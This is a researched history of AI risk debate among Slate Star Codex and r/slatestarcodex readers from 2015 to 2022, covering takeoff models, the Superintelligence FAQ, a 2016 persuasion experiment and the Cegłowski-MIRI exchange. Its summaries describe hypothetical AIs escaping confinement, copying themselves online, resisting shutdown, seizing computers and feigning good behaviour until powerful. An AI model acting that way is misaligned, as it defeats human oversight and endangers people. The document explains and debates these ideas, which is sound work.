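# AI risk discussion on r/slatestarcodex before ChatGPT, 2015 to 2022

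## The subreddit, the blog and the arguments its readers knew

r/slatestarcodex is a discussion forum on Reddit, a website made up of many thousands of such forums, or subreddits, each with its own subject and volunteer moderators. Its name comes from Slate Star Codex, a blog on science, medicine, philosophy and politics that the psychiatrist Scott Siskind launched in February 2013 under the pen name Scott Alexander. The blog became a main gathering place for the rationalist community, a movement concerned with reasoning, bias and the future of artificial intelligence. Alexander often wrote about the dangers of advanced AI, and his readers argued about them on the subreddit and elsewhere for years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

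A reader, not Alexander, created the subreddit to discuss the blog's posts and related topics, according to Slate Star Codex's *RIP Culture War Thread*, Alexander's 2019 account of the forum's troubles. Alexander held the title of honorary moderator but, apart from occasionally removing spam, left the running of the subreddit to volunteers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *De-sneering my life*, described him as little more than a figurehead there. Alexander thanked eight of the volunteers by name in Slate Star Codex's *We’ve Got Five Years, What A Surprise*, his anniversary post of February 2018. Their leader, who went by Bakkot, also built features for the blog's comment section.

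Automated accounts such as u/dwaxe reposted new essays to the subreddit, according to readers commenting in 2025 on Astral Codex Ten, as Alexander's blog has been called since 2021. They said Alexander himself seldom wrote on the subreddit except under his own essays or posts that responded to him. He was far more active on the blog. For Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025), a reader collected about 1.8 million comments left on the blog since 2013 and counted 11,249 by Alexander, more than all but two other people had written. A critic of his views on AI had a fair chance of a reply from him when commenting beneath the post itself, but would mostly have argued with other readers on Reddit.

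The subreddit's early size is hard to establish. Alexander gave no founding date beyond "several years" before 2019. In the same post he quoted a participant called rwkasten, who spoke of more than 15,000 participants in the forum's political thread but may have meant subscribers. An undated third-party mirror of the subreddit's front page, topped by a post titled *intellectual discourse as emotional validation*, listed 66,740 subscribers, but its posts discuss events of late 2024, two years after ChatGPT. There is no dated figure for the years in between. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results 2020* (2020) covers 8,043 people who filled in the blog's questionnaire, but that number doesn't show how many of them used Reddit.

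### The culture war thread and the moves of 2019 to 2021

The subreddit's first big change came when posts on Trump, gender and race, which drew the strongest feelings, began to take over. The moderators confined all such topics to a single thread, known as the culture war thread. Alexander wrote in 2019 that it had run for three years, so it began around the start of 2016. Most of the subreddit went back to cognitive science, medicine and other calmer subjects. Alexander's list of the disruptive topics does not include AI, and a discussion of superintelligence could have its own thread.

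The political thread meanwhile grew into a community of its own, with thousands of comments a week, some from people who had never heard of the blog. It also drew enemies, who treated Alexander as its host. Strangers called him a Nazi and posted his real name, and one person posed as a patient and phoned the clinic where he worked to try to get him fired. In about October 2018, after what he described as a nervous breakdown, he asked the moderators to move the thread somewhere unconnected to his blog.

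AI was one reason for that request. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that he had found new reasons to think the blog could contribute to important causes, including AI, and that this would be harder in the middle of a harassment campaign. Nine moderators and other stakeholders voted on the proposal, which passed 5 to 4. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019) released a reading of his account on 23 February 2019. By then the thread had moved to a new subreddit, r/TheMotte, where the top post received 4,243 comments within a week.

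The split makes it harder to trace what this readership thought about AI. The new forum, r/TheMotte, was open to posts on anything related to science, politics or philosophy, according to its sidebar. After February 2019, a regular of the culture war thread might have written about AI there, and a search of r/slatestarcodex would miss those posts.

On 23 June 2020, Alexander deleted every post on the blog because, he said, a reporter for *The New York Times* planned to publish his full name. He restored the posts in July with commenting switched off. He opened the successor blog, Astral Codex Ten, on 21 January 2021, after leaving his job and making his name public himself.

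The blog had no working comment section for seven months, starting within weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-3, the language model that did most to change the argument about AI before ChatGPT. Readers who wanted to discuss GPT-3 had to go elsewhere. The subreddit stayed open, but not everyone moved there. Users of The Motte, the website to which r/TheMotte's community later moved, recall that a group of mostly blog commenters and subreddit readers founded another forum, Data Secrets Lox, that summer. One of these Motte users joined it because they had no Reddit account and did not want one. Commenting on the blog resumed in 2021 at a lower level. Posts averaged roughly 300 to 400 comments at the start of Astral Codex Ten, compared with 400 to 600 in the last years of the old blog and a peak in April 2016, according to the 2025 study of the comments.

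### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the basic argument

Much of what these readers argued about came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, which studies how to keep very capable AI from doing harm. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a group blog on reasoning and AI around which the rationalist community formed. Alexander wrote there before he launched Slate Star Codex. Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, presented many of the same concerns in a more academic form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought them to a much larger public.

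Readers disagreed about Yudkowsky's standing. In the Slate Star Codex comments under the 2019 post, a reader named Viliam complained that people found worry about superhuman AI silly when it came from Yudkowsky but serious when Elon Musk said something similar. Another reader, LadyJane, replied that Musk had a record of success in technology, whereas many who had heard of Yudkowsky took him for a crackpot, and that it was fair to go by a person's record.

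The argument the two writers made has several parts, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

Bostrom defines superintelligence as a mind that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field that matters, including scientific research, planning and persuasion. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. The definition is based on what a system can do and leaves open whether it is conscious.

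Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The idea behind a fast one is older than either writer: the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one still, and so on. Bostrom put the question as a ratio. If I is the system's intelligence, O the effort and skill going into improving it, and R the difficulty of improving it further (he called this recalcitrance), then

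dI/dt = O / R.

Suppose the system does most of the work of improving itself, so that O grows in proportion to I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R falls in proportion to 1/I, the growth rate is proportional to I², and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. Physical limits would stop it well before then, but the growth would still be very steep. If R rises quickly enough, because the easy improvements come first, progress slows down. Nobody had measured R, and much of the disagreement between believers in fast and slow takeoff was about how R would change as intelligence rose.

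Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, and slow if it took decades or centuries. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would be far faster than any growth in economic history, so two people could make the same forecast and disagree about whether to call it slow.

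The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The thesis depends on a narrow meaning of intelligence, as skill in predicting the world and choosing means to an end. Intelligence in this sense need not lead a machine to see such a goal as pointless, as many people first expect. The machine could know everything about human morality and use that knowledge only to predict what people will do. Philosophers who think that recognising a moral truth in itself gives a rational being a reason to act have grounds to dispute the thesis. The thesis implies that intelligence cannot be relied on to bring good values, not that strange goals are likely.

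Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means. A machine built to make paperclips and one built to cure cancer would both do better if they kept running, acquired resources and prevented anyone from changing their goals, since an agent whose goal has been replaced will no longer pursue the original one. Even without malice, such a machine would have reason to act against people, because they might switch it off or because they occupy land and use energy it could use. The claim assumes a system that makes plans to bring about states of the world and pursues them with few limits. It was unclear whether real AI programs would be like that, especially once the most impressive ones were language models trained to predict text.

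Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky earlier called this aim "Friendly AI". One difficulty is stating the goal correctly. Bostrom imagined a machine that is told to make people smile and follows the instruction literally, by paralysing their facial muscles into permanent grins. Even if the goal were stated correctly, training would still have to produce a system that pursues it. The other claims explain why the problem seemed urgent. If orthogonality holds, greater intelligence will not by itself give a system good values. If instrumental convergence holds, a system with the wrong values will resist correction. If takeoff is fast, there may be no time for a second attempt.

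Alexander wrote the Superintelligence FAQ to introduce newcomers to this reasoning, and tested a draft on his readers in an experiment reported in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. Some of his readers already knew the arguments. When he titled his 2018 anniversary post "We've Got Five Years", a commenter on Slate Star Codex said they had hoped for a new estimate of the time left to solve alignment. On the subreddit's mirrored front page from late 2024, a post about paperclip maximisers began by saying that many readers would already know Bostrom's example. Both remarks show that a writer could expect readers to understand such references, but they are poor evidence of what those readers believed.

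### What survives of the discussion

Many of the old threads are still on Reddit, except for anything their writers or the moderators have since deleted. Finding and preserving them has become harder. The software developer Simon Willison noted in July 2024 that Reddit now told all automated visitors to stay away, and that Google appeared to be the only search engine still allowed in. In August 2025 he quoted a report in *The Verge* that Reddit would also block the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine stores dated copies of web pages. The archive could still record Reddit's homepage, but not individual posts, comments or user profiles. If nobody copied a thread before then, there may be no independent way to check its original text.

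Some conversations survive outside Reddit only in fragments. The website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen holds a saved exchange that begins with a comment by jadecitrusmint, who passes on a rumour that OpenAI would soon have a successor to GPT-3 and argues that such models have no will of their own. The copy contains one branch of a longer thread, with two comments deleted but their replies intact. It has no title, date or subreddit name, so it cannot be counted as an r/slatestarcodex discussion without further proof. The same site has a page from r/TheMotte on which only the sidebar survived. The *r/SneerClub archives* also preserve threads from a subreddit that existed to mock the rationalist community.

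Saved threads like these can show that somebody made an argument in a particular place, but not how common the argument was, because people tend to save and link to threads they find striking. Measuring that would require something close to the whole forum. One suitable source is Pushshift, a project Jason Baumgartner began in 2015 to copy Reddit's posts and comments in bulk. Reddit cut off general access to the service in 2023, but copies of the older files still circulate. A researcher could use them to work out what share of all posts on r/slatestarcodex from 2015 to 2022 concerned AI.

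A keyword count would need some care. The 2025 study of the blog's comments searched for politically sensitive words, and its pattern for "transgender" also matched "transport" and "transparent", an error noticed too late. Searching for the letters "ai" would produce far more false matches, while searching for "AI risk" could miss threads on paperclips or takeoff that never use the term. Nobody appears to have published such a count for the subreddit, so it is unknown whether AI was one of its main subjects in these years or an occasional one.

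## The Superintelligence FAQ and the 2016 test of its persuasiveness

Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) answers questions a doubtful newcomer might ask about Bostrom's case. The copy on LessWrong is dated 20 September 2016, two days before Alexander invited readers of his blog to help test a draft. An editor's note on LessWrong describes the FAQ as out of date but still a solid introduction. In 2023, one LessWrong user was still giving it to newcomers, but wished for something more recent.

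### How soon machines might overtake people

In 2016 no AI could pass a first-grade reading test, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Alexander accepted that human-level AI might be decades away. He cared more about how long human-level AI would then take to become superintelligent, because people could still study and correct it during that time.

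He invented two scales of intelligence to show how much that period could vary. On both, computers are as intelligent as rats in 2020 and gain two points a year.

| Level | First scale | Year reached | Second scale | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
| "Village idiot" | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
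| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |
| As far above Einstein as Einstein is above the "village idiot" | 340 | 2190 | 110 | 2060 |

(At two points a year, the first step on the first scale should take ten years, not fifteen. The other intervals are right.)

On the first scale, which Alexander called a slow takeoff, people have fifty years between a machine of average human ability and one equal to Einstein. On the second, which he called a moderate takeoff, they have one year, and superintelligence follows five years later. He preferred the second scale because of the evolutionary record. Evolution took about fifty million years and major changes to the brain to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees, but about five million years and minor changes to get from chimpanzees to humans. The difference between an average person and Einstein is ordinary variation within one species.

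The two forecasts differ only because of how he spaced the animals and people. By keeping the rate at two points a year on the second scale, he also assumed that engineers would find hard what evolution had found hard. His other evidence was the progress of Go programs. In 1997 the best program beat an eleven-year-old child only with a large handicap in its favour. By September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional in an even game, but in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Machines did pass quickly through the human range in Go, though it is a single game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

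Alexander also took up Ng's comparison. He imagined 100 colonists settling on Mars, with their number doubling every twenty years and the planet able to support 10 billion. He calculated that if they started to worry when Mars was three-quarters full, they would have had 458 years to prepare and would have six left. The correct figures are about 523 years and eight, but his point still holds if progress in AI really is exponential.

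### Forty breakthroughs a year

Alexander described a fast takeoff as one lasting days or weeks. His first argument for one was about hardware. AlphaGo ran at about 0.5 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second), while TaihuLight, the fastest supercomputer of 2016, reached almost 100. A human-level program moved from a machine like AlphaGo's to one like TaihuLight might become more intelligent, and even if it didn't, it would think 200 times faster. At that speed, an Einstein who made one revolutionary discovery every five years would make 40 a year.

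Alexander then supposed that these discoveries were about AI, and that the program used each one to speed itself up by 10%. At 40 a year, the first takes about 9.1 days. If each interval is 10% shorter than the last, the next two take 8.2 and 7.4 days, and the time needed for all of them together is

9.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 9.1 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 91 days.

An endless series of breakthroughs would therefore fit into about three months. The interval between them falls to one second after about 129 breakthroughs, and the infinitely many that remain take ten more seconds. Alexander rounded his intervals and reached the one-second mark late on 29 March, but the exact sum puts it at the start of April. He called the process exponential, but it is faster than that, because exponential growth gives a finite speed at every date. It is the I² case of Bostrom's equation.

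The result depends on the gain per breakthrough never shrinking. If the first breakthrough shortens the interval by 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the interval settles at about 7.4 days, which raises the pace from 40 breakthroughs a year to about 49. If the gains shrink more slowly, as 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, the pace keeps rising but never becomes infinite.

Alexander had no measurement to support a constant 10%. He wrote that the cycle would stop at some physical limit, and he offered the example as one of several possibilities. He defended taking steep trends seriously by pointing out that the world economy once took a thousand years to double and now takes about ten, a pace that would have seemed absurd to a medieval observer.

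Some Slate Star Codex readers saw the weak point. Asked for the best argument against worrying about AI, the commenter lofticries named strongly diminishing returns to research on intelligence. Another commenter, roystgnr, thought cost would slow AI's progress. The first human-level program, roystgnr argued, might need one of the ten largest supercomputers, at tens of thousands of dollars a day. Computing would have to become perhaps a hundred times cheaper, which would take about a decade at past rates, before the program's work could dwarf that of all human AI researchers. roystgnr allowed that a sudden improvement in software could shorten that time, but thought one very unlikely.

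### Escape, confinement and simple goals

Alexander had to explain how a very intelligent program, which is still only a program on a computer, could hurt anyone. He wrote that humans control lions through intelligence alone. One unarmed person among lions would die, but a superintelligence would have a civilisation around it to use. It might manipulate people, as Hitler did, or copy itself onto every computer on the internet. He also cited Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who became a multibillionaire by posting a design on a forum. These cases show that one person can gain great power through words or code. They are weaker evidence about what greater intelligence would add, because Hitler and Nakamoto both needed millions of people to go along with them.

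Alexander also considered whether careful researchers could keep such a machine locked up. He imagined one in an airtight chamber deep in a cave, with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to. It would be useless until somebody acted on its answers, but doing so would give it a way to affect the world. It might, for example, design a cancer drug that doctors then injected into millions of people. Other laboratories would also build their own machines. Chess programs as strong as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran on ordinary laptops about ten years later. Even if twenty teams kept their machines in caves, the twenty-first might be less careful.

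The Superintelligence FAQ describes a machine whose only goal is to cure cancer, and which judges plans by how much cancer remains, how quickly they work and how likely they are to succeed. Launching every nuclear missile would score well on all three, because it would quickly and reliably leave nobody alive to have cancer. Alexander compared the machine's indifference to its makers' intentions with contraception. People understand that evolution gave them sexual desire for reproduction, but they use condoms anyway.

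Even a harmless-sounding goal can cause trouble if it has no end point. A machine told to calculate as many digits of pi as it can in a year might manage a trillion on its own computer, 200 trillion if it seized TaihuLight, and even more with every computer in the world. It would also resist being switched off. This is another example of instrumental convergence, an idea Alexander credited to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

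Alexander then went through the obvious remedies. Testing a weaker version may fail, because a machine that expects to become more powerful has a reason to behave well until then. A rule against killing people leaves the original goal in place and gives the machine a reason to find a loophole, such as building a copy of itself without the rule. Ordering the machine to do what its programmer wants could lead it to change what the programmer wants. Alexander was more hopeful about tying the order to people's present wishes, but nobody knew how to program that, and success might hand enormous power to whoever ran the company. The best outcome he could describe was a machine that shared human morality, which philosophers have failed to define for thousands of years.

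Readers challenged Scott Alexander most on goals. Under Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), the post that opened the test, a commenter named PGD could not accept that a machine set on turning the universe into paperclips was intelligent. Another, Susebron, answered with the narrow meaning of intelligence that the orthogonality thesis depends on. Loquat objected on practical grounds that a factory program would need to know about metal and machinery, and saw no reason for anyone to teach it psychology and hacking. If its makers did let it learn everything, Loquat added, they would surely use it for more than paperclips. A newcomer called realitychemist replied that the paperclip machine was a simplified illustration, and that adding more goals would help only if some of them protected people.

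In the comments on the results post, a reader called Anonymous Bosch asked why a machine able to improve itself beyond human limits would never acquire common sense. Alexander answered on Slate Star Codex that the machine could say what common sense required, but would have no reason to follow it when its goal required something else. Anonymous Bosch replied that the example of evolution supported the opposite conclusion, because if human intelligence lets people set aside what evolution built them for, a far more intelligent machine could surely set aside the goal of making paperclips.

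The comparison supports Alexander's case in part, because it shows that a mind can understand its maker's purpose without adopting it. It also supports his critics in part, because people have many desires and revise them, unlike a machine that keeps one goal forever. But a machine whose goals can drift is no safer, since, as a commenter named Reasoner pointed out, one built to be kind to humans might drop that goal too.

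### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander had already used this reasoning against OpenAI's plan to make its work available to everyone. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others had announced OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, in December 2015. When the journalist Steven Levy asked them whether the plan would help a "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AIs controlled by many people would keep the occasional bad actor in check.

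Days later, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander objected that everyone in this exchange assumed somebody could control the machine. He imagined a race between two other characters. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test for as long as necessary, while Dr. Amoral wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win any fair race because skipping the tests is faster, so Alexander hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. He argued that open publication would remove that advantage. Dr. Amoral could download the principles Dr. Good had worked out and switch the machine on while Dr. Good was still running tests, so the most careless person in the world would set the pace of development.

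Much of this argument depends on a fast takeoff. Alexander gave the example of an AI that was as smart as a cow on 1 January and had begun building a ring around the sun by 1 February. He supported it with an early version of the compressed scale, with cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99 and modern humans at 100. If progress is that sudden, he argued, publication is dangerous even when the machines obey their owners, because Dr. Evil could overpower a government before it noticed. He conceded that if progress is slow, there will probably be many AIs of similar strength, and people can adjust them until they cooperate. The main question would then be who owns them, and OpenAI's plan would make the most sense.

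He said much less about a world where takeoff is slow but control is still difficult. Careless users could do harm there too, but others would have time to see the failures and respond. His case against openness therefore depends mainly on a fast takeoff, which would be far worse if control is difficult.

OpenAI's founders discussed the essay within weeks. On 2 January 2016 somebody emailed Musk a link to it and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. The sender's name is blacked out in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) gives it as Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, OpenAI's chief rival. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied with an accurate summary of the essay, which he said was about a hard (fast) takeoff. He thought OpenAI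 should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Sharing everything was right for the time being, he wrote, because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) published part of this exchange during its legal dispute with Musk, as evidence that he had never expected it to give away its most advanced systems. The emails show that the founders understood Alexander's argument, but they don't show that he changed their plans. The *OpenAI Email Archives* show that Altman had already proposed in November 2015 that the board must approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

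### The persuasion experiment

By September 2016, Alexander wanted to know whether his introduction was better than existing ones, and whether such essays change minds at all. He posted an invitation on Slate Star Codex for everyone to take part in a test, especially people who knew nothing about AI risk or thought it was stupid, and about 3,000 people did.

Alexander assigned each participant one of five essays based on the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk: Tim Urban's from the website Wait But Why, a draft of Alexander's FAQ, and pieces by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, asked whether we live in a simulation and served as a control. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written their essay. About 70% read to the end. About half of the participants answered the questions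 both before and after reading. The rest answered only afterwards, in case people who had answered before just adjusted their earlier answers, but the two groups gave similar results.

Alexander had chosen his main question in advance, which was how concerned people were about AI risk on a scale from 1 to 10. The average answer rose by 0.5. Readers of the AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than the control group, but the differences between the four essays were not significant. On Slate Star Codex, he also reported average answers to five narrower questions.

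| How likely is it that… (1 to 10) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| we invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Every change except the zero was statistically significant. Alexander concluded that his readers doubted a fast takeoff and the arrival of human-level AI this century more than they doubted that a superintelligence would win a war. A commenter named switchnode noted that the scale ran from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a 1 could have meant 10% or almost zero. Because the scores are not probabilities, multiplying them would not give these readers' estimate of the overall danger.

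A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained, and every group that had read an AI essay was still significantly more concerned than the control group. Alexander recommended Urban's essay over his own but admitted he might be reading too much into noise.

### What the readers disputed

A commenter called suntzuanime thought politeness might explain the result, since people could easily tell that an essay was meant to persuade them and might have raised their scores to be agreeable. Suntzuanime asked whether the experiment would work "if someone less beloved than you tried to run it." Alexander replied that some control readers had wondered what their essay had to do with AI, so they had evidently not realized it was the control. He added that half the sample had no earlier answer to raise. Suntzuanime pointed out that a polite reader without an earlier answer could still choose a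 higher number. Alexander hoped to repeat the survey after a year, when people would have forgotten which essay they had read, but two readers immediately said that they would remember.

In the comments, one participant, sconn, admitted feeling obliged to show some increase so as not to seem closed to argument. Another, flockoflambs, who was in the control group, recognised the control essay and repeated their earlier answers as best they could remember. If many people behaved like these two, the groups' answers would differ even if no essay had convinced anybody.

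PedroS used Alexander's data to count how many people each essay had persuaded. The share was between 61.9% and 64.3% for the four AI essays, and 50.4% for Carroll's essay, which made no case about AI risk. PedroS did not explain how the count was done, but if the numbers are right, much of the change in answers was not caused by arguments about AI. Thecommexokid had asked for a group that answered the questions twice without reading anything, which would have shown how much answers change on their own.

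Salem suggested that reading about AI risk had merely brought it to the front of people's minds, since four quite different essays had much the same effect. The control could not test this because it was about something else. An essay arguing that AI is harmless could have tested it. If its readers had also become more concerned, the likely cause would have been attention to the topic rather than the arguments.

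Danielfrank raised the problem of dropouts. The first survey had 3,627 respondents and the follow-up had 2,347, a loss of 35%. People who disliked the subject may have left, making the essays look more persuasive than they were. Alexander answered that the 0.5 rise had happened within the first survey, on a single day, and that the average had since fallen by about 0.2. That addresses the immediate effect, but the claim that two-thirds of it lasted is less secure, because people who had lost interest in AI risk may have been less likely to take the follow-up.

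The experiment also reached few of the newcomers for whom Alexander wrote the FAQ. Only about 2% of participants had never heard of the debate, and 60% knew it fairly well. The 38% who knew a little, about 1,000 people, became 0.8 points more concerned, which he judged too close to the overall increase of 0.5 points to count as a clear difference.

All the participants came through the blog, and Alexander gave no separate figures for members of the subreddit, so the results don't measure opinion there. He described his readers as "heavily selected for liking my writing". Several called Cantor's essay dry and academic. Cantor was surprised, because it had done well on two other Reddit forums, r/programming and r/philosophy.

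## Disputes over Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and the skeptics

Five weeks after Alexander started his persuasion experiment, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb about why clever people come to fear superintelligence so easily. The published text, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), is subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People".

Cegłowski took one of his starting points from Alexander. As a young man, Alexander had read a series of crackpot histories and believed each one until he read the rebuttal. The histories contradicted one another, so he concluded that he could not trust his own judgement of such arguments, which he called epistemic learned helplessness. Cegłowski said he had the same weakness, and used to drive home from the airport convinced by late-night radio that a UFO was about to abduct him. He therefore examined the arguments for AI risk on their merits,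 but also asked what sort of people believed them and what the belief did to those people.

Yudkowsky's institute replied point by point in January 2017, in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*.

### Cats, emus and paperclips

Cegłowski began with the word "intelligence", which can mean skill at reasoning, language, predicting people or designing AI. Nobody knows whether these make up a single quantity that a machine could have more of. He suggested that human intelligence might be a trade-off, and that a much cleverer mind might be crippled by despair. MIRI answered that the argument does not depend on the word. Humans build submarines, particle accelerators and medicines, and mice do not, though human brains evolved for none of these tasks. Some mental abilities must therefore be useful for many purposes. This is a good reason to think general ability exists, but it doesn't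 show how far above the human level it can go. Cegłowski had called that an empirical question that nobody knew how to answer.

He also doubted that intelligence brings power. He argued that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out the emus in the 1930s. MIRI replied that a program with an internet connection could trade shares, send email and hire somebody to catch the cat. It added that people are easier to influence than cats because they understand language and act on abstract ideas. MIRI also argued that repeated conflicts favour the more intelligent side. Its example was rats, which people once fought with clubs and now fight with poison and birth control. But rats still live in every large city, so the example suggests that the more intelligent side gains ground over time, not that it wins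 quickly.

Cegłowski rejected the orthogonality thesis. He said that complex minds probably have complex motives, and that a real paperclip maximiser might spend its time writing poems about paperclips. MIRI compared such a machine to a company that maximises its net present value, a simple goal that requires a lot of complicated planning. A machine that scores plans by the number of paperclips they produce will rank a factory above a poem. This shows that a complex mind can have a simple goal, but not that engineers would build one. Cegłowski had also described a brilliant roommate who did little except smoke cannabis and play *World of Warcraft*. MIRI agreed that people are not maximisers and that machines with limited ambitions might avoid the disasters Bostrom described. However, it thought that companies would have little reason to build such machines and that nobody yet knew how to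 specify a limited task precisely.

The two sides also disagreed about how quickly a machine could learn. Cegłowski expected the first AI to need years of contact with the world, much as children do. MIRI pointed out that software can pool experience. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has 100,000 consultations, about as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A year of the service's records would contain nearly 50,000 years of one doctor's experience.

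In its other example, MIRI wrongly said that AlphaGo had probably played about as many training games as Lee Sedol. The program had played millions against itself. Programs of that kind needed far more practice than people and made up for it with speed. That works for a board game, which a computer can play thousands of times a minute, but not for laboratory experiments that take months.

One of Cegłowski's objections is a reason for concern about AI. He said that programmers cannot even make a secure webcam, so they would surely fail to write a flawless moral code for a self-improving machine on their only attempt. MIRI agreed, and said this was why it wanted to study systems that people could correct after a mistake.

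MIRI ended with five beliefs, and said that giving up any one of them would make its author much more sympathetic to Cegłowski:

- The orthogonality thesis is true.
- More computing ability brings more power, other things being equal.
- Machines can use that ability to improve themselves, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.
- Companies have strong economic reasons to build autonomous systems that maximise a goal.
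- Human empathy depends partly on special features of the brain, so a problem-solver without it would be easier to build.

All five are claims about facts. Somebody could share every one of MIRI's values and still reject its conclusion by doubting the third.

### Judging an idea by its believers

Cegłowski's other arguments would apply even to somebody who found the case for AI risk convincing. He imagined visitors in robes and beads who had irrefutable proof that a UFO was coming. A sensible person, he argued, would notice the robes and conclude that this was a cult. He saw similar signs in what he called AI alarmism, whose followers believed in a godlike being, an approaching apocalypse and several routes to immortality, and needed money. He said they multiplied tiny probabilities by enormous numbers of future people until no other problem seemed worth working on. He also said some had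 begun to act like the scheming machines they feared, citing Sam Altman as his main example.

MIRI accepted that an odd appearance is some evidence against an idea, but argued that it should count for little once a person has heard the reasons. Anyone who bet against the Wright brothers because earlier attempts at flight had failed would have lost. A clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 is as easy to mock as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5, so mockery doesn't show which is right.

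This is a good reply for people who can check the arithmetic, but Cegłowski was mainly talking to people who couldn't, and who knew from experience that a good speaker could convince them of almost anything. MIRI also wrote that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that people can tell them apart by their arguments and results. In 2017 people had made many arguments about superintelligence but couldn't test them on one, because none existed.

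Part of this dispute was about values. Cegłowski worried about poverty in California and surveillance, and he disliked appeals to trillions of unborn people because communist governments had used the same kind of promise to excuse present hardship. The moral question of how much future people should count matters less if the danger is large and near, because then people already alive are also at risk.

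### Lists of experts

Others had suggested before Cegłowski that only a strange subculture believed in AI risk. In May 2015 the writer Ramez Naam published an article on what AI researchers thought of the danger, quoting several who dismissed it. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*, repeated the view of one of them, a computer scientist at Brown University, that predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" were not realistic.

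Alexander responded within days, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, with his own list of ten living researchers, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as well as Alan Turing and I. J. Good. He wrote that both skeptics and believers thought a few bright people should start work on the problem but nobody should panic or ban AI research, and he did not want to suggest that the field had split into two camps. Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory and perhaps the best-known skeptic, had said that even a very unlikely and distant danger deserved some thought and precautions. The Future of Life Institute's *what ai researchers say about risks from ai* (2015) reprinted this part of the argument two days after the first comments appeared on the blog.

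The list showed that some serious researchers were concerned, but not that everyone on it shared Bostrom's fears. Alexander had included anyone who expected either extreme danger or a "near-term singularity", meaning a sudden transformation of the world by superhuman machines. Hans Moravec, for example, welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. Some of the people listed had also been influenced by the writers whose reputation was in question. Russell credited Bostrom and Omohundro with explaining the danger, and Omohundro cited Yudkowsky. Turing and Good are better evidence that the idea is not peculiar to rationalists, because they wrote about machines overtaking people decades before LessWrong existed.

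In the blog's comments, Harald K compared the researchers to astrophysicists who believe in life on Mars, because people who are optimistic about finding it are more likely to enter the field. Alexander answered that critics could not dismiss AI researchers as biased and everybody else as ignorant, or there would be nobody left to trust. Steve Johnson replied that both groups might well be untrustworthy, and that nobody can be an expert on something as poorly defined as intelligence.

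Another commenter, Doctor Mist, thought the danger needed no definition. He imagined a program that screens phone calls and is told to put its owner's wife through as fast as possible. After its owner gives it access to a bank account, it considers laying a private cable to save a hundredth of a second, and poisoning a salesman who keeps tying up the line.

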